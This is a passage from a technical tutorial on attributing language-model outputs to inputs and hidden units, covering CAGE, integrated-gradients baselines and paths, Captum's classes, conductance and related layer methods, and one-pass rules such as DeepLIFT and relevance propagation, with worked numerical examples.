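1. Use any attribution method to score the prompt and all earlier output for each generated token, and average the scores into sentences.
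2. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide by the total so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1.
3. Trace every path from the answer back to the prompt, multiply the shares along each path, and add up the products.

If A is the matrix of shares, the last step computes A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Each successive power of A covers paths one link longer.

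Suppose sentence 1 of the prompt accounts for 0.8 of the influence on a model's written reasoning, and sentence 2 accounts for 0.2. The direct influence on the final answer is 0.1 from sentence 1, 0.3 from sentence 2 and 0.6 from the reasoning. Sentence 2 has more direct influence on the answer than sentence 1. Adding the influence through the reasoning reverses the order, because sentence 1 then gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and sentence 2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

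Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they inserted irrelevant sentences into math problems and measured how many of the relevant sentences got roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE beat direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40 percent. Most of the improvement came from methods that remove or replace sentences. With integrated gradients, CAGE raised the score from 0.55 to 0.64 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.38 to 0.41 on the smaller Qwen, but lowered it slightly on both 8-billion-parameter models.

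CAGE also improved the scores in all 120 comparisons on deletion tests, which remove the top-scoring sentences and measure how far the answer's probability falls. The average gains were 11 to 16 percent, but some individual gains were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 (lower is better). The choice of underlying attribution method often mattered more than whether CAGE was used. On long questions with Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients with CAGE scored 0.412, while attribution by removing sentences scored 0.341 without CAGE. That comparison favours removal, since both the method and the test replace sentences with the same end-of-sequence token.

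Replacing negative scores with zero makes a sentence that counted against the answer look the same as one that had no influence. Walker and Ewetz defend the replacement by arguing that negative shares flip sign from link to link and cancel out. They also report that the scores consistently become less faithful without either this constraint or the rule that shares sum to 1, but their results are mixed. For one method on Qwen 3 8B, dropping the sum rule slightly improved the deletion score, from 0.351 to 0.346. Because every sentence's influences must sum to 1, CAGE gives relative influence and no longer shows how much the log probability changed.

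### What the baseline treats as absence

The baseline defines what it means for a word to be missing. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, 2 for "Colosseum" and 1 for "in", and the target is twice the first number plus three times the second. This target is linear, so integrated gradients gives the same scores as ablation with the same baseline, and only the baseline can change the ranking.

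| Baseline | What replaces a word | "Colosseum" | "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding (0) | No signal | 4 | 3 |
| Padding token (−2) | A filler token | 8 | 9 |
| Average embedding (1) | A blend of the vocabulary | 2 | 0 |
| "The Louvre is in" (−1, then 1) | Another landmark | 6 | 0 |

"Colosseum" ranks first with three of the baselines and "in" with the other. All four sets of scores are correct answers to different questions.

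Normally no word has an embedding of zero, so the model wasn't trained on this seemingly neutral baseline. The average embedding has typical values, but it doesn't correspond to a word either. Using it as the baseline also gives low scores to words whose embeddings are close to it, just as a black baseline gives low scores to black pixels in an image.

Padding tokens fill out short texts in a batch, and models normally ignore them. Many generative models have no padding token. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial uses the end-of-sequence token for padding, and Walker and Ewetz use that token's embedding as their baseline for integrated gradients. This token normally marks the end of a text, so when it appears in the middle of a prompt, the scores may partly reflect the model's response to an apparent ending. Models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks, have a mask token that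 stands for an unknown word. This is closer to what people mean by absence, although these models train on sentences with a few blanks, not on sentences made only of blanks.

Using a counterfactual sentence as the baseline makes the comparison explicit. Miglani and colleagues recommend baselines that fit the context, because removing words or inserting padding can produce text unlike anything the model trained on. Their example replaces "Dave" with "Sarah" and "Palm Coast" with "Seattle". The scores then address a narrower question, such as why the model chose golf for someone in Palm Coast rather than someone in Seattle. Words that the two sentences share get an input attribution of zero. Activation patching uses the same kind of paired prompts.

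A single replacement city may be unusual, so Captum can also draw replacements from lists and average the results. It lets users group words that belong together, so that "Palm Coast, FL" becomes "Seattle, WA" and not "Seattle, FL". For integrated gradients, the original and replacement sentences also need the same number of tokens, because the method interpolates between the two embeddings at each position. Ablation doesn't have this restriction, because it runs the model on the new text.

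Sometimes deleting part of the prompt is the natural way to make a baseline. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four sample movie reviews before asking it to classify a fifth. Their baseline was the prompt without the samples, which is still ordinary text. All four samples, including a positive one, made the correct answer, "Positive", less likely.

### The path between two words

The model receives words as token ids, which are row numbers in the embedding table. Averaging ids is meaningless. If "Colosseum" had id 400 and the baseline token had id 0, the halfway point would be id 200, which could be any word.

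Captum therefore runs both the input and the baseline through the embedding layer and draws a straight line between the resulting vectors. The default baseline is 0, but when the inputs are token ids, this means token number 0, not a vector of zeros. In GPT-2's vocabulary, token 0 is an exclamation mark, so the default compares "The Colosseum is in" with four exclamation marks. Anyone who wants a baseline of zero vectors has to give the model embeddings directly.

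Even when the line runs between two embeddings, almost no point on it is the embedding of a real token. The midpoint between "Colosseum" and a padding token, for example, is just the average of their embeddings. Integrated gradients still includes the gradients at such points in its average, though they may not reflect how the model treats real text.

Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays near real words. Starting from the input word, the method picks a nearby word in the direction of the baseline, then another, until it reaches the baseline. Real words rarely lie exactly between two others in every coordinate, so the method shifts each chosen word's embedding until no coordinate reverses direction along the path. The path still runs from baseline to input, so completeness holds apart from numerical error. But each position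 in the text follows its own path, so the words at a given step may not form a plausible sentence together.

Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients (2023) instead moves one word at a time, usually from a mask token, while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. This keeps the context realistic but changes what the scores mean. For F = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, ordinary integrated gradients gives each input a score of 3. The sequential method holds x₂ at 3 while x₁ moves from 0 to 2, so x₁ scores 6, and x₂ scores 6 by the same calculation.

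This follows from completeness. Only one word's embedding changes along the path, so the scores of its entries must add up to F(x) minus the value of F with that word masked, which is what ablating the word measures. Before the method's final rescaling, the integral therefore gives each word the same total score as ablation, which takes only one extra forward pass per word. The integral adds information only when scores for individual embedding entries are needed.

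### Steps and the convergence delta

Captum uses 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature by default. It also offers the trapezoid rule and Riemann sums that sample the left end, right end or middle of each interval. By default, it processes all 50 points in one batch, which can exhaust memory on a long prompt, but users can split them into smaller batches. The number of gradient evaluations also grows with the length of the answer, so an answer of 15 tokens takes 15 × 50 = 750.

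Captum can also return the convergence delta, which is the error in the total of the scores. Comparing the delta with the change in the target shows whether the error is large. A delta of 0.1 is small if the log probability rose by 10 but not if it rose by 0.2.

If more steps don't shrink a large delta, the baseline may be the cause. Many models rescale each vector to a standard size before every block, so halving an embedding barely changes what the first block receives. On a path from a zero embedding, much of the change can then happen very close to zero, where there may be few sample points. Low numerical precision is another possible cause. Tan and colleagues note that running a model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can shift logit differences by about 0.5, which more steps won't fix. A small delta shows only that the sum is accurate, not that the baseline was a sensible choice.

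### From embedding entries to one score per token

To get one score per token, Captum adds up the scores of the token's embedding entries, following the code that Sundararajan's group published for BERT. Some researchers take a norm instead, usually the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The two methods can rank tokens differently. A token whose entries score 3, −3 and 0.5 has a sum of 0.5 and a norm of 4.3, while a token whose entries score 1, 1 and 0 has a sum of 2 and a norm of 1.4.

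Summing a token's scores across embedding dimensions is a better default than taking their norm. The sum keeps the sign, so it separates tokens that support the output from tokens that oppose it, and it preserves completeness. Unlike the norm, it also doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes of the embedding space. A norm can still show that large scores cancelled within a token, but it can't be read as the token's share of the output.

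Token scores can also be combined into scores for longer units, such as sentences. Summing them preserves completeness but tends to favour long sentences. Walker and Ewetz average them instead, which avoids this bias but loses completeness. Tan and colleagues exclude the start-of-text token when they scale their scores, because it often receives a disproportionately large score.

### Captum's classes for generative models

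Captum added its tools for generative models in version 0.7. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes two main classes. LLMAttribution works with methods that change the text and rerun the model, such as ablation and Shapley values, and can explain a probability or a log probability. LLMGradientAttribution works with gradient methods. The Llama 2 tutorial lists only layer integrated gradients for this class, but the Captum code also accepts layer versions of gradient SHAP and gradient times activation.

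If the user doesn't supply an answer to explain, both classes have the model generate up to 25 tokens without random sampling. Users who want to score phrases instead of tokens need the first class, because the gradient class accepts only tokens. Both return one score per input unit for the whole answer and, for most methods, a table of scores for each output token. Neither returns a convergence delta, so users of the gradient class have to compare the totals by hand or call the underlying method directly.

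The tutorial applies the gradient class, with its default baseline, to the prompt about Dave. The word "lives" got the highest score, ahead of the city and the occupation. The tutorial doesn't test this result by replacing the word, and a different baseline might well have given another word the highest score.

The current package page lists version 0.9.0, which requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. Captum Insights, a visual interface that older guides mention, ended with version 0.8.0.

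### Settings to report

Someone repeating an attribution on text would need to know:

- the model, its numerical precision and the Captum version
- the exact target, including any contrast token, and whether the model wrote the answer or the user supplied it
- the baseline as the model received it, with the actual token or vector and any tokens held fixed
- the path, the integration rule and the number of steps
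- the convergence delta, next to the change in the target
- how embedding entries became token scores, and how token scores became scores for words, sentences or whole answers

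## Scoring hidden layers and neurons

Token scores show which words an output depends on, but not which parts of the model turned those words into the output. Researchers have adapted integrated gradients in several ways to score the model's hidden units. The formulas look nearly identical but can give very different scores on the same network.

A network with one input, x, is enough to show how they differ. Its hidden units are h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and its output is their product, F = h₁·h₂. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, h₁ rises from 0 to 2, h₂ from 0 to 4 and F from 0 to 8. The gradient of F with respect to each unit is the value of the other unit.

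Let h_j(α) be the activation of unit j when the model runs on the interpolated input x′ + α(x − x′), and let g_j(α) be the gradient of the target with respect to unit j at that point. The unit's activation changes by Δh_j = h_j(1) − h_j(0) from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). In the example, h₁(α) = 2α and h₂(α) = 4α², so g₁(α) = 4α² and g₂(α) = 2α.

### Activation and gradient times activation

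The simplest score is the activation itself, h_j(1), which gives 2 and 4. It ignores the target, so a neuron gets the same score whether the target is "Rome" or "Paris". *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) also points out that a ReLU's activation is never negative, so it can't show whether the neuron raised or lowered the output.

Gradient times activation brings in the target:

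h_j(1) × g_j(1)

This gives 2 × 4 = 8 for h₁ and 4 × 2 = 8 for h₂, a total of 16, which is twice the output. The method extends the slope at the input all the way back to zero, which can badly overshoot. Suppose the output is max(h − 1, 0) and h is 1.1. The output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the unit scores 1.1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues place h just below 1 in their version of this example, but the gradient there is 0. The problem appears only above 1.)

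### Conductance

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through a given unit. The derivation starts from the ordinary score of input i:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα

If every route from the input to the output passes through the chosen layer, the chain rule splits the gradient into one term per unit:

∂F/∂x_i = Σ g_j × ∂h_j/∂x_i, summed over the units j of the layer

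Keeping only the term for unit j gives the conductance of that unit for input i:

Cond_ij = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ g_j(α) × ∂h_j/∂x_i dα

The unit's total conductance, Cond_j, is the sum of its conductances over all inputs. If we fix an input and sum over all the units in the layer, we get back IG_i. The total conductances of a layer therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), as the input scores do.

Conductance also gives the expected scores in simple cases. If the output is a·h₁ + b·h₂, the scores are a·Δh₁ and b·Δh₂. A unit scores zero if it never affects the output or if the inputs never affect it. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that conductance is the natural way to extend integrated gradients, but they don't prove that it is the only method with such properties.

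Computing the formula as written requires the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to the input, so a layer of 10,000 neurons would take 10,000 extra backward passes at each step. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested only 100 images because their implementation scaled poorly.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found that those gradients aren't needed. On the straight line, input i has the value x′_i + α(x_i − x′_i), so x_i − x′_i is just dx_i/dα, the rate at which the input moves. Moving it and the sum over inputs inside the integral gives

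Cond_j = ∫₀¹ g_j(α) × [Σ ∂h_j/∂x_i × dx_i/dα] dα

By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path:

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ g_j(α) × dh_j/dα dα

This is the formula for a path method, applied to the hidden layer. The straight line between the two inputs produces a curve of activations, and conductance is integrated gradients along that curve. In the example, it gives

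Cond₁ = ∫₀¹ 4α² × 2 dα = 8/3

Cond₂ = ∫₀¹ 2α × 8α dα = 16/3

The scores add up to 8. With h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical, the path is a parabola from (0, 0) to (2, 4). As with the earlier input paths, the area under the curve is the score of h₁ and the area above it is the score of h₂.

### Computing conductance cheaply

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps, multiplying the gradient by the change in the unit's activation at each step:

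Cond_j ≈ Σ g_j(k/m) × [h_j(k/m) − h_j((k − 1)/m)], summed over k = 1, …, m

Computing the sum takes one forward and one backward pass per step for the whole layer. The sum has no factor of 1/m because the changes in activation already shrink as the number of steps, m, grows.

With four steps, x takes the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The score of h₁ is 0.5 × (0.25 + 1 + 2.25 + 4) = 3.75. For h₂, the changes are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and the gradients are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which gives 6.25. The total of 10 is too high because each gradient comes from the end of its step, and here the gradients grow along the path.

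Captum takes the gradient from the start of each step instead. With the same four steps, this gives 1.75 and 4.25, a total of 6. Averaging the two versions gives 2.75 and 5.25, close to the exact 2.67 and 5.33. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the start-of-step version gives a total of 7.84.

Captum's layer conductance nominally defaults to 50 steps of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, but the code uses only that rule's points, not its weights. The result is still a start-of-step sum, so it lacks the high accuracy that the rule has for ordinary integrated gradients. Gauss–Legendre points also exclude both ends of the path, so the sum omits any change between the baseline and the first point. This could matter with a zero-embedding baseline, where much of the change can come early, so it's worth requesting the convergence delta and trying more steps.

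### Internal influence and IG-inputs

Two other methods follow the same path through the inputs but ignore how each unit moves along it.

Internal influence is the average gradient:

∫₀¹ g_j(α) dα

It gives 4/3 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. The scores add up to 7/3, which has no particular meaning because the formula doesn't use the units' activations. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues define the measure more generally, as a unit's gradient averaged over any set of inputs the user chooses, such as one photo, all photos of cats, or the points on a line from a baseline to an input. Captum implements the last of these.

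Leaving out the activation can reverse the sign of a unit's score. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a hidden unit h = −x with output F = h. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. Conductance gives the unit −1, but internal influence gives it +1. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Internal influence is positive because raising h would raise the output, while conductance is negative because it also accounts for the fall in h. Leino and colleagues themselves distinguish influence, meaning sensitivity, from attribution.

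IG-inputs restores the scale by multiplying the average gradient by the unit's total change:

Δh_j × ∫₀¹ g_j(α) dα ≈ Δh_j × (1/m) × Σ g_j(k/m), summed over k = 1, …, m

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores the connections between a model's components, with a contrasting prompt as the baseline. A connection's score multiplies the change in the sending component's output between the two prompts by the gradient at the receiving component's input, averaged over several steps along the path between the prompts. Five steps were enough in the paper's experiments. Averaging also allows the target to be the divergence between the model's normal output distribution and its distribution after a patch. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the unpatched input, so a single gradient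 taken there is zero and can't be used to score connections. Averaging avoids this problem because the gradient is nonzero partway along the path.

In the example, IG-inputs gives 2 × 4/3 = 8/3 for h₁ and 4 × 1 = 4 for h₂. The score for h₁ matches its conductance because h₁ moves at a constant speed. The score for h₂ is below its conductance of 16/3 because h₂ moves fastest near the end of the path, where its gradient is also largest, and a plain average gives that stretch no extra weight. For each unit, the gap between the two methods is the covariance, along the path, between the unit's gradient and its speed. This covariance is 4/3 for h₂, so the IG-inputs scores add up to 20/3 instead of 8.

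Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, regard IG-inputs as a misspecified version of conductance that is still a reasonable approximation when units' activations change at a fairly constant rate along the path. Conductance uses the same passes through the model and additionally needs only the activations at each step, so there is little reason to prefer IG-inputs for scoring neurons.

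### Layer IG and IG-activations

Layer IG doesn't interpolate the input at all. It runs the model on the baseline and on the input, records the layer's activations in both runs, and draws a straight line between them. With h(0) and h(1) for the whole layer's activations and β for the position on the new line, the score is

Δh_j × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j (h(0) + β(h(1) − h(0))) dβ

In the example, the line passes through (2β, 4β). The score of h₁ is 2 × ∫₀¹ 4β dβ = 4, and the score of h₂ is 4 × ∫₀¹ 2β dβ = 4. They add up to 8, but conductance splits this total differently because it follows the parabola instead of a straight line.

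The network cannot produce most of the points on that line. The midpoint, for example, is h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, but h₂ always equals the square of h₁, so no value of x produces this pair. Conductance uses only activations that the network computes from some input, although in a language model the interpolated embeddings are themselves unlike real text.

Conductance can give strange scores when a hidden unit reverses direction along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues note that such reversals can occur, and take them as a sign that paths containing them are useful. If the second unit is changed to h₂ = x(2 − x), it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. The output starts and ends at 0, yet the conductances are 4/3 for h₁ and −4/3 for h₂. Layer IG gives both units zero, and resetting either unit to its baseline value would not change the output. A large conductance can therefore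 reflect behavior that occurs only at inputs between the baseline and the input being explained.

IG-activations also interpolates activations, but it treats each unit as if it were an input:

Δh_j × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j (h_j set to h_j(0) + βΔh_j, everything else as on the input) dβ

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced this variant to score SAE features and used ten steps. For data without paired prompts, the paper uses zero as the baseline activation. It defines the effect as the target's value after patching minus its value before, so a unit that supports the target gets a negative score.

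If h₁ moves alone while h₂ stays at 4, the score of h₁ is 2 × 4 = 8. If h₂ moves alone while h₁ stays at 2, the score of h₂ is 4 × 2 = 8. Each score equals the effect of resetting that unit to its baseline value because nothing else changes along the path, which is also why sequential integrated gradients reproduces ablation. A single forward pass with that unit patched would give the same result.

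The calculation saves time only when many units move in the same pass. Marks and colleagues note that units which don't depend on one another can share passes, and that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. Arora and colleagues write the formula for one unit at a time. If all the units of a layer move together instead, the formula becomes layer IG, and the scores in the example drop from 8 and 8 to 4 and 4. Anyone comparing results from IG-activations therefore needs to know which units moved together.

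Interpolating activations takes more passes in deeper models because each layer must be interpolated separately. Scoring the MLP neurons of a 32-layer model with ten steps per layer takes 320 forward and backward passes. Interpolating the inputs instead takes only ten, because each backward pass yields the gradients for every layer. Hanna and colleagues report that interpolating activations was slower than their own method and performed about as well.

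Some papers print the formulas without dividing by the number of steps, m. Marks and colleagues omit the factor 1/m from IG-activations. Arora and colleagues include it in their main text but omit it from both IG-inputs and IG-activations in an appendix. With ten steps, the formulas without this factor, taken literally, would turn a score of 8 into 80. The ranking of units stays the same, but the sum of their scores is no longer meaningful, and many more units would pass a fixed cutoff for "important".

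### The scores side by side

| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient times activation | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Internal influence | 4/3 | 1 | 7/3 |
| IG-inputs | 8/3 | 4 | 20/3 |
| Conductance | 8/3 | 16/3 | 8 |
| Layer IG | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Ablating one unit | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Only conductance and layer IG divide the output of 8 between the two units. Neither method predicts the effect of ablating a unit, because setting either unit to zero removes the whole output. The two ablation effects add up to 16, so no method's scores can both match them and add up to 8.

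The choice of method therefore depends on the question. Ablating a particular neuron directly measures the effect of removing it. Conductance and layer IG are better for dividing an output into shares, and they differ in which intermediate states they pass through. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network and regret that recent benchmarks don't use it. Researchers now test many alternatives to conductance on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares methods for locating circuits.

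### Layers that carry only part of the signal

Conductance and layer IG are complete only if the layer carries everything that reaches the output. The full residual stream at all token positions meets this condition, but the neurons of one MLP don't, because the residual stream also carries information around them.

For example, suppose the output is F = x + h, with h = 2x, and x goes from 0 to 1. The output rises by 3, but the conductance of h is 2, because the other 1 reaches the output without passing through h. The score of a layer containing only h therefore doesn't add up to the change in output.

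This makes Captum's convergence delta misleading for such a layer, because the delta compares the sum of the scores with the full change in output. In this example, the delta would be −1 regardless of the number of steps. Captum's layer IG also still runs the original prompt through the rest of the model while it varies the chosen activations. For layer IG on an MLP, it is therefore better to compare the sum with the target on the prompt minus the target when all of that MLP's neurons are set to their baseline values.

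Scores from different layers also overlap. If a neuron in layer 5 affects the output through a neuron in layer 10, both get credit for the same effect, so adding the conductances of the two layers counts that effect twice.

### Ablation tests from 2018

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four of these methods on two convolutional networks, before anyone applied the methods to large language models. The networks were Inception, which classified photos, and a model that classified the sentiment of reviews. They scored filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the input. A filter's score was the sum of its neurons' scores.

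For each of 100 photos, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time, and measured how far the logit of the predicted label fell. They repeated the process with the other methods. They also ran an ablation test on 100 sentences with the sentiment network. The correlations between scores and ablation effects were as follows:

| Method | Image model | Sentiment model |
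|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation ranked first on both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues discounted this result as partly an artifact of the test. They argue that ablating one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient with a large step, so the test favours a method based on the gradient at the input.

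This objection is fair if the goal is to divide up an output. In the h₁·h₂ example, gradient times activation matches both ablations exactly, but its scores add up to twice the output. The high correlation is a success if the goal is to predict single ablations, though it may not carry over to deeper models. The sentiment network has only ten neurons between the pooled filters and its final logit, which leaves little room for the nonlinear effects that make gradients unreliable.

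The correlation for internal influence was negative because the measure leaves out two factors that conductance includes. One of them, the embedding values, was mostly negative in the sentiment network, so omitting it tended to reverse the sign. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) later applied the same family of measures to a language model.

When several filters were ablated together, conductance was better than internal influence at identifying the filters that a prediction depended on. Removing filters in order of conductance, highest first, changed a photo's predicted label after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters were removed. Only 3 of the 100 photos needed more than ten removals. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 photos.

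Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested whether the top filters could distinguish between classes. They chose four sets of five labels, such as five kinds of boat, picked filters with each method, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the average accuracy was 69 percent for conductance, 57 percent for gradient times activation, 49 percent for internal influence and 47 percent for activation. With 20 filters, the gap between the top two methods narrowed, with conductance at 88 percent and gradient times activation at 84 percent. The results suggest that conductance finds informative filters, but a filter can carry information about a class without the network relying on it.

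Experiments by Leino and colleagues complicate the ranking, because internal influence did better in VGG16, another image classifier. For each of five classes, they kept only the most influential units of one layer and set the rest to zero. For sloth bears, the reduced network recognised 75 percent of the photos, compared with 36 percent for the full network and 44 percent when they chose the units by activation. They tried keeping many different numbers of units and reported the best result for each method, so the figures somewhat overstate how well both methods work.

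Shrikumar and colleagues found almost no difference between conductance and a single gradient on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from the baseline, then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance with ten steps and 457.3 for the gradient at the input times Δh_j, the neuron's difference from its baseline value. In the second, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass, did better than both. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from the similar errors, since a single gradient fails when a network saturates.

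Lundstrom and colleagues later tested average conductance by pruning ResNet-152, a much deeper image classifier. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed the model's accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring ones first generally reduced accuracy less than removing neurons at random. In a layer near the output, the order of removal made little difference. The researchers suggest that importance was spread evenly there, as one might expect in a network that distinguishes 1,000 categories.

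These results support using conductance to rank units in image networks, but not treating it as the best predictor of a single ablation's effect.

### Splitting a neuron's score by input

The formula for Cond_ij also shows which inputs a neuron's score comes from. Captum calls this neuron conductance. In the miniature Colosseum network from earlier, neuron A is ReLU(2c + p), neuron B is ReLU(p), and the target is 2A − B. The inputs c ("Colosseum") and p ("in") both go from 0 to 1. The conductances are:

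| | "Colosseum" | "in" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The row sums are the layer scores from the earlier table, and the column sums are the input scores.

Neuron conductance is easy to confuse with Captum's neuron integrated gradients, which does not take the final output into account. For neuron A, conductance gives the inputs scores of 4 and 2, while neuron integrated gradients gave the earlier scores of 2 and 1. Here the scores differ only by A's weight of 2 in the target. In a real model, the neuron's effect on the target varies along the path, so the two methods can rank the inputs differently. Shrikumar and colleagues also use the name Neuron Integrated Gradients for their fast version of total conductance, which Captum calls layer conductance.

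Captum's neuron conductance returns one score per embedding entry, not per token. It needs the neuron's gradient with respect to the input, so it is practical for a few selected neurons but not for a whole layer. With the default settings, it integrates using the trapezoid rule, so its scores may not sum exactly to the neuron's score from layer conductance.

Dhamdhere and colleagues used this split to look for filters that handle negation in the sentiment network. They ran it on "this is not good" and found three filters with high conductance, most of it from the words "not good". They then searched about 4,000 movie-review sentences for others where these filters had high conductance. Many of the matches contained negation or a similar qualification, such as "if not memorable", though some were unrelated. Filters found in the same way for "not bad" gave a cleaner list, with phrases such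 as "never boring" and "never fails".

Dhamdhere and colleagues concluded that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that these filters often contribute when a sentence contains negation. A list of high-scoring sentences doesn't show how often the filters contribute little to other sentences with negation, and they didn't test whether ablating the filters makes the network misread "not good". That test would be easy to run and would give much stronger evidence about whether the network needs them.

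Lundstrom and colleagues start from a chosen part of the input and score every neuron in a layer by how much of that part's contribution it carries. For a prompt containing the word "Colosseum", this would show which neurons carry that word's contribution. At each point on the path, the method moves only the chosen inputs slightly toward their final values, records how much each neuron changes, and multiplies that change by the neuron's gradient. This takes one extra forward pass per point, rather than a backward pass for every neuron.

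Lundstrom and colleagues scored the neurons in a layer using a photo of two traffic lights. Removing the 1 percent that scored highest for the right-hand light moved the input attributions to the left-hand light, and the model's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the 1 percent with the highest total conductance instead scattered the attributions across the image and lowered the confidence to 0.939. The first group of neurons does seem specific to the right-hand light, but the check is partly circular because the researchers used integrated gradients both to rank the neurons and to compute the input attributions they judged the ranking by.

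## One-pass rules: DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and RelP

Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every step. With Captum's default of 50 steps, explaining one output token for each of a thousand prompts takes 50,000 backward passes, which is a lot for a model with billions of parameters. Arora and colleagues add that the scores are noisy on deep models and that accurate ones require heavy computation.

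Several methods avoid the integral by changing the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the local slopes of all the operations between a unit and the target. These methods replace some of those slopes with numbers that describe an operation's whole output rather than its response to a tiny change. For a function of one variable, the average slope between baseline and input is the rise divided by the run, so no integral is needed. For min(2x, 1) with baseline 0 and input 1, the slope at the input is 0, but the average slope is 1/1 = 1, the same value the integral gave.

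The shortcut is not exact for a whole network, because multiplying average slopes layer by layer generally gives a different result from averaging the full product along a path.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues built DeepLIFT on this idea in 2017. The user picks a reference input, which plays the role of the baseline, and the software records every activation on both the reference and the actual input. At a nonlinearity, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input. For min(i₁ + i₂, 1), with both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0:

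multiplier = (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0.5

score of each input = 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

The gradient at this input is 0, but the DeepLIFT scores add up to the output of 1.

Rescale shares a weakness with integrated gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), both give the whole output of 1 to x₁. A network can compute this function as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The ReLU receives 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0, the same as at the reference, so its multiplier is 0 and x₂ gets no credit.

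DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive contribution of 1 and the negative contribution of −3 separately. It adds them in both orders and averages the change each one makes to the ReLU's output. The output rises to 1 and then falls back to 0 if the positive contribution is added first, and stays at 0 if the negative one is. The average change is 0.5 for the positive contribution and −0.5 for the negative one. Because the network subtracts the ReLU's output, x₁ scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ scores 0.5, which are also their Shapley values.

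DeepLIFT's advantage in Shrikumar and colleagues' 2018 handwritten-digit experiment came from its RevealCancel rule. In the second convolutional layer, the mean absolute error was 145.7 for DeepLIFT and 255.5 for neuron integrated gradients, their fast version of conductance. With the Rescale rule alone, DeepLIFT's error was 255.1. In the first layer the gain was smaller, with errors of 422.2 and 457.9.

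DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, while neuron integrated gradients took 564 seconds with ten steps. The implementation probably explains much of this gap. Using 100 steps instead of ten only about doubled the runtime, to 1,083 seconds, which suggests a large fixed overhead. Shrikumar and colleagues note that better batching would help.

Gaining this speed means giving up implementation invariance, which DeepLIFT violates in the earlier example with nested ReLUs because its multipliers depend on intermediate activations.

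### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the target's value, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this down to the inputs. Each unit's share is its relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the method's principle as conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the same logit.

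In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

R_i = Σ (x_i W_ij / z_j) × R_j, summed over the units j above, where z_j = Σ x_i W_ij

Software adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the miniature Colosseum network, neuron A receives 2c + p = 3 and has a relevance of 6. "Colosseum" supplied 2 of the 3, so it gets 4 of that relevance, and "in" gets 2. Neuron B passes its relevance of −1 to "in". The totals are 4 for "Colosseum" and 1 for "in", as before.

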